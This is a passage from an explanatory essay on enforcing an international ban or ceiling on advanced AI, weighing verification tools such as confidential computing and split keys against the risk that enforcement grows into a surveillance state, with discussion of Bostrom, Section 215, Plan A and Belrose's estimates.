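4. The program returns one answer, such as whether any training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and deletes the records.

The program can answer only the questions somebody thought to include. A human inspector reading code to measure a training run might notice an unfamiliar and dangerous method, but a program that added up FLOP would not. The answer is also only as reliable as the records, so inspectors would need another way to know the company had submitted all of them.

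The three big American cloud companies already sell confidential computing, but using it to prove facts about AI training is much less advanced. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that cloud companies could not yet verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the data, and that more research might make this possible. Confidential computing can also work against inspectors, since a customer can use it to hide a forbidden training run from the cloud company.

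### Approval by several parties

A warrant already requires two parties to agree, the police who request it and the judge who approves it. Encryption can enforce a similar rule. For example, a computer can split the key to a set of records into five shares and give each to a different person. Any three people can combine their shares to open the records, but two shares reveal nothing about the key. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979.

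The number of key holders who must agree determines how the system fails. Suppose each of five key holders has a 10 percent chance of approving an improper request and a 10 percent chance of refusing a justified one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an improper request succeeds | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
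| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

Requiring three approvals protects well against both mistakes only if the key holders decide independently. If one government appointed all five, they might all approve whatever it wanted. If a treaty gave the United States and China one share each and required both shares, either country could block an investigation of itself, as it could on the draft treaty's council.

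Companies already use this software to protect valuable keys. Governments would still have to choose the key holders and make sure no one kept an unencrypted copy of the records. The key holders would also need time to consider each request, during which the owner of a suspect data center could erase its files.

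## Does enforcement lead to a surveillance state?

Sealed records and split keys protect people only while governments respect them. Some opponents of an AI ban expect governments to push such limits aside as enforcement gets harder. They fear a surveillance state, which watches most of its people most of the time and can punish them for what it sees. Their argument has five steps:

1. The compute needed to build a dangerous AI keeps falling.
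2. A lasting ban must therefore reach ever smaller and more private computers.
3. Governments can reach those computers only by watching ordinary people.
4. Governments keep the powers they have built and turn them to other uses.
5. The resulting tyranny could be as bad as the danger that the ban averted.

The conclusion follows only if all five steps hold. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). That risk would still be alarming, so it matters which steps are less than 80 percent likely.

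### How long a ban would have to last

The compute needed to train a dangerous model is falling quickly, but a pause of a year or two would probably end before anyone could train one on a laptop. The argument that enforcement leads to a surveillance state is about bans that last much longer.

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett saw a 10 to 50 percent chance of such a ban, with governments delaying the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and setting no fixed end date. Governments might not plan a delay that long. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause could be extended in the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

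Matthew Barnett also argued that falling prices would undo restrictions on hardware. Suppose a ban made chips eleven times as expensive. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so it would return to its old level in 7 to 10 years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, the higher price would delay AI development by less than two years. He concluded that only a global police state could plausibly sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades, though he called this uncertain.

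These calculations assume that chips and algorithms keep improving during the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), would stop that progress too. The website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the surveillance objection on a page titled *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* The page concedes that a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years if research continues. But it argues that a ban now need not affect the average person more than nuclear controls do, because leading AI still requires so many specialised chips. On this view, falling compute needs are a reason to impose the ban early.

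Stopping advances in algorithms would also limit freedom. Small teams produce many of these advances and publish them online, so a government would have to restrict what researchers may study and say. Matthew Barnett thinks this would take an unprecedented monitoring apparatus. It would involve far fewer people than a search of private computers, but a ban on publishing mathematics is a serious restriction however few people it affects. One country that ignored the ban could also undo everyone else's work.

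Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China jointly set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it gradually instead of imposing a permanent ban. If the ceiling rose as fast as the compute needed for a given capability fell, the smallest project able to break it would stay the same size, and inspectors could keep watching only large sites. This works only if each capability is safe to allow by the time a small project can reach it.

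### Would watching a few large sites be enough?

The blogger Scott Alexander defends Plan A in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register and submit to inspections. Data centers would also publish basic facts about their training runs and prove they were running the code they claimed. Alexander compares this to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies face inspections and much paperwork, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and most people never notice the system.

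Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation. An expert he consulted guessed it would move from the 20th to the 95th. Both guesses are about the burden on companies, not surveillance of citizens.

The comparison with medicines gives some reason for concern, because American pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a state database, and these databases hold records on millions of ordinary patients. Federal drug agents have demanded such records without a judge's warrant, and Oregon went to court in 2012 to resist these demands. A chip registry would be less personal only if it left out consumer devices, because the buyers of other chips are mostly companies.

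Plan A does leave people's phones and computers out of enforcement at first. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Astral Codex Ten points out that not even the Chinese government could enlist that many in secret.

The estimate is much less reassuring for a ban on a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed to repeat today's frontier run fell tenfold a year, then after three years the run would take 0.005 to 0.01 percent of the world's 8 billion devices, or 400,000 to 800,000. If it fell threefold a year, the run would still take 15 to 30 million. These figures are rough, but they show why the case for watching only large sites depends on the threshold staying high.

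For now, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would lead to monitoring in few homes. It allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and few people own more than that, since 16 cost about half a million dollars. Scher and colleagues also oppose monitoring consumer computers. If someone later found a way to train a dangerous model on a few gaming computers, governments would have to accept the risk, find a defence against the model or extend the rules to those computers.

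Plan A would start by regulating devices rather than their owners, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. If production of consumer hardware were heading for twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, Plan A would cap production, redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or both. But users may find ways around the redesign. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards designed to slow the mining of one cryptocurrency, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed the limit. Older devices would also remain in use for years. So governments could delay moving from regulating factories to watching people, perhaps for a long time, but nobody has shown that they could avoid it forever.

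### Bostrom's case for mass surveillance

The best-known account of what watching everyone could involve is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its policing or its global governance. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

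Mass surveillance becomes relevant when individuals can easily cause great destruction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed such common materials from circulation. The threat of punishment would not have stopped everyone either, because a few people would destroy a city whatever happened to them. If one person in a million would do this, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom thinks states would then need to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack.

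He illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device everyone would have to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI would look for suspicious activity. An officer at a monitoring station would review anything the AI flagged, and could question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system would blur intimate body parts, and other people and software would watch for abuse by the officers.

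Bostrom says that if the tag each person wore cost about $140 a year, the whole system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate based on a design. False alarms could also be expensive. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once in ten years, officers would have to review about 2.2 million false alarms a day.

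He admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone more guarded and conventional. If the wrong group captured a world government, no rival state would be left to try something better. He also considers building the system in advance and leaving it switched off, since construction would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A later government could then switch on what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

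Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and doesn't give an overall verdict on surveillance, which critics often miss. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that attacks the freedom tag, objects that Bostrom analyses mass surveillance without recommending it. The essayist replies that the policy summary in Bostrom's paper says the world would need real-time surveillance everywhere to be able to deal with inventions of this kind. Both are right about the text, because Bostrom claims that surveillance would be necessary in a particular emergency but leaves open whether its benefits would outweigh its harms.

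AI does not clearly fit that emergency today. Leading models need thousands of rare chips, and Bostrom agrees that restricting materials works well when they are scarce. He mentions that AI might create a different danger, in which a few powerful states have strong reasons to act destructively. Watching private citizens would do little to prevent that, and he thinks it could make conflict between states worse. AI would be much more like his easily made bomb if a dangerous model's weights leaked, because a copy might run on a few chips.

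### What Bostrom's critics add

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that this kind of reasoning turns possible dangers into grounds for emergency powers. A threat such as an approaching army is specific and eventually ends, whereas a risk is a condition that might someday lead to harm, so measures against it can spread to almost any activity and never stop. They also ask who would decide what "humanity" needs, and warn that a global security elite might pursue its own interests in humanity's name. That warning applies directly to an AI treaty run by a few powerful states. But they are discussing how people should think about security, and do not explain how else to stop one person with a terrible weapon.

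Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and the effect would have to be very large to defeat Bostrom's argument. A system that stopped 99.9 percent of 8,000 attackers would miss eight. If oppression tripled the number of attackers, the system would miss 24, still far fewer than the 8,000 who would go unstopped without it.

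*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues for protective inventions over surveillance. Cheap vaccines and better masks, for example, could make an engineered virus much less deadly without anyone wearing a tag. The commenter replies that Bostrom's emergency is by definition one where such defences are not enough. Another adds that a defence may have to be in place everywhere, because an attack needs to succeed only once. Still, the essay identifies a gap in the argument for surveillance, since a government should have to show that no defence would be enough before it watches everyone.

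### Powers that spread and powers that stayed limited

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act is a well-documented case of a monitoring power that expanded. Congress passed the law weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and this section let the FBI demand business records for investigations of terrorism and spying. In 2006 a secret court began approving its use to collect phone records in bulk from Americans, most of whom were not suspected of anything. The public learned of this only through Edward Snowden's leak in 2013. Jim Sensenbrenner, the congressman who had introduced the act, said that Congress never meant to allow this. In 2014 a government oversight board could not identify a single investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference.

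In that case, the same purpose came to justify watching far more people. The purpose can also change, as it did in Sacramento, where a utility's records of electricity consumption were later used to find cannabis growers.

Nuclear safeguards have stayed much closer to their original purpose. The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants since the 1960s. After it missed Iraq's secret programme, states gave it more powers to find nuclear material, but inspectors have not become a general police force. *If Anyone Builds It* cites nuclear treaties as evidence that banning one more technology would not lead to totalitarianism.

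Weapons inspections can be misused, however. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspectors in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. That was spying on a government rather than on its citizens, but it gave other states a reason to distrust inspectors.

The difference between these cases depends a lot on what the authorities were looking for. Nobody enriches uranium at home, so the IAEA has no reason to enter homes, but phone records cover almost everyone. Drug laws show the same pattern. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American ban on cocaine led to surprise raids, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports, whereas controls on medicines mostly stayed in factories and pharmacies. Cocaine dealers can work from any house, while legal Xanax comes from a few factories. Enforcement of an AI treaty would probably stay limited if it covered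 only large data centers, and become much more like the ban on cocaine if it had to cover home computers.

Enforcement could also expand beyond data centers. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes extending monitoring and production caps to robots. In its scenario, the United States may have 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one costs roughly $200,000, which would make the permits worth about $16 trillion in total. If governments sold them, they would have a large financial reason to keep the system after the original danger had passed. However, the proposal openly includes the robot rules, and they apply to industry, so they would widen enforcement without monitoring people's private lives.

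A supporter of Plan A can reply that surveillance is already spreading without any treaty. American banks report suspicious payments, and rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 require chipmakers to check some customers' identities. Astral Codex Ten also cites a mass shooting in Canada. About a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier debated whether to report the attacker's ChatGPT conversations to the police. Plan A would stop consumer AI services from keeping such conversations. These examples do show that surveillance already exists, but a new source of data can be more dangerous when the government already has others to combine it with.

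### Expiry dates, courts and divided control

Legislators can give a monitoring power an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to keep it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it repeatedly, and it lapsed only in March 2020. For much of that time, the public could not object to the government's collection of phone records because people did not know about it. An expiry date therefore needs to come with a requirement that the government publish, before each vote, how it has used the power and what it found.

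If a whole treaty had an expiry date, a cheat would know how long to wait. It would be safer to let the chip registry continue and set short time limits on powers that affect private people. Lawmakers could also require a new vote before inspectors search smaller sites. That would conflict with proposals to let an expert panel lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. The panel could react in weeks, while a legislature might take years, but each reduction could bring many more people under the rules.

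Courts were slow to correct the use of Section 215. The secret court normally heard only the government's side. In May 2015, nine years after bulk collection began under that section, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. People had trouble suing earlier because they could not prove that anyone had watched them. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related programme for this reason in February 2013. A duty to notify people after an investigation would help them sue. But no treaty can create independent courts in a country that doesn't have them, so inspection rules that are well controlled in one member state could be open to abuse in another.

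Bostrom's main safeguard is divided control, in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the system, and each sees only what it needs. Cryptography can enforce the requirement to agree, but the parties also need a reason to refuse improper requests. The United States and China would each resist use of the system against itself, but neither would have much reason to object if the other watched its own citizens more closely. Each might even demand that the other do so to make cheating harder, and a government could then tell its people that the treaty required the surveillance.

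The rules can also change after the system is built. In a discussion of the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's defenders grants that the two governments could start with the plan and later switch to a more authoritarian version without the promised privacy for users. But the defender adds that every other proposal carries the same danger, and that Plan A at least spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries.

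The most helpful safeguard is to build equipment that can't do what a tyrant would want. Whoever controls a list of data center chips can learn almost nothing from it about who attends a protest. A switch that can turn chips off is more dangerous. If people come to rely on AI for news, work and advice, a government that decides which models may run has a powerful means of censorship, even if it never reads anyone's messages.

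### Could tyranny be as bad as the danger?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a global pause would probably fail, and that if it succeeded, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much. In a comment, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if the pause worked. Belrose saw only a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by developers failing to make AI share human aims.

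A simple calculation shows how much depends on these numbers:

reduction in catastrophe risk needed = chance of tyranny × badness of tyranny relative to the catastrophe

The table gives the reduction, in percentage points, at which a ban would break even if these were its only effects.

| Chance that the ban causes tyranny | Tyranny equally bad | Half as bad | A tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 35 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
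| 5 percent | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 percent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

On Belrose's figures, a ban could prevent at most 2 percentage points of risk, so it would not be worthwhile even if tyranny were only a tenth as bad. Someone who thought a ban would prevent 20 points could support it if tyranny were half as bad. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, so for them nearly any chance of tyranny in the table would be acceptable.

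Belrose gave no calculation for the 30 to 40 percent. The estimate combines different kinds of enforcement, from an ordinary treaty with inspections to a world authority with military powers. When another commenter pointed this out, Belrose agreed that an ordinary treaty might be enough but thought global governance would very likely be necessary. The record of nuclear safeguards suggests a much lower figure for a treaty that inspects a few hundred data centers, though 30 to 40 percent is easier to believe for a ban that tries to control every computer for decades.

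How bad tyranny would be is just as uncertain. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that states, including the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, have carried out many of history's deadliest killings, and that a world government with total surveillance could do worse because people could not flee abroad and no foreign army could overthrow it. But extinction is permanent, and tyrannies have ended before. Matthew Barnett agrees that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state. He would accept the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence was strong enough.

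### Secret projects can concentrate power too

Without monitoring, a tyranny could also come from AI itself. Astral Codex Ten argues that if developers keep control of their systems, the most likely result of the current race is that one company wins. That company might take over much of the work people are now paid to do, and its government might then seize the company or share in its power. If the project stayed secret, the public, the courts and the legislature would have no time to respond. Plan A aims instead for about ten AI companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. This is a forecast for a world that follows the plan, so it is weak evidence that monitoring would spread power.

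A partial slowdown could make a secret project more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that chips and published research would keep accumulating while the rules stopped companies from using the riskiest methods. A project that broke the rules could use all those methods at once, and might reach superintelligence within a week. That speed is speculative, since no AI has improved itself so quickly. But under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it could take about a week to get from a complaint to an inspection, even if nobody obstructed the process.

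If such a rapid advance is possible, inspectors will want alarms that work continuously. In a large data center, these would mostly monitor machines. They would be much harder to justify in offices and homes, but a government that feared a secret project would be under great pressure to install them there anyway.

Governments are among the most likely owners of a secret project, and they would also run the enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties that bar both governments and companies from building superintelligence. If a government could exempt its own laboratories, the monitoring would hold back all its potential competitors. Its citizens could not inspect a military data center, so they might depend on foreign inspectors to find out what their government was building.
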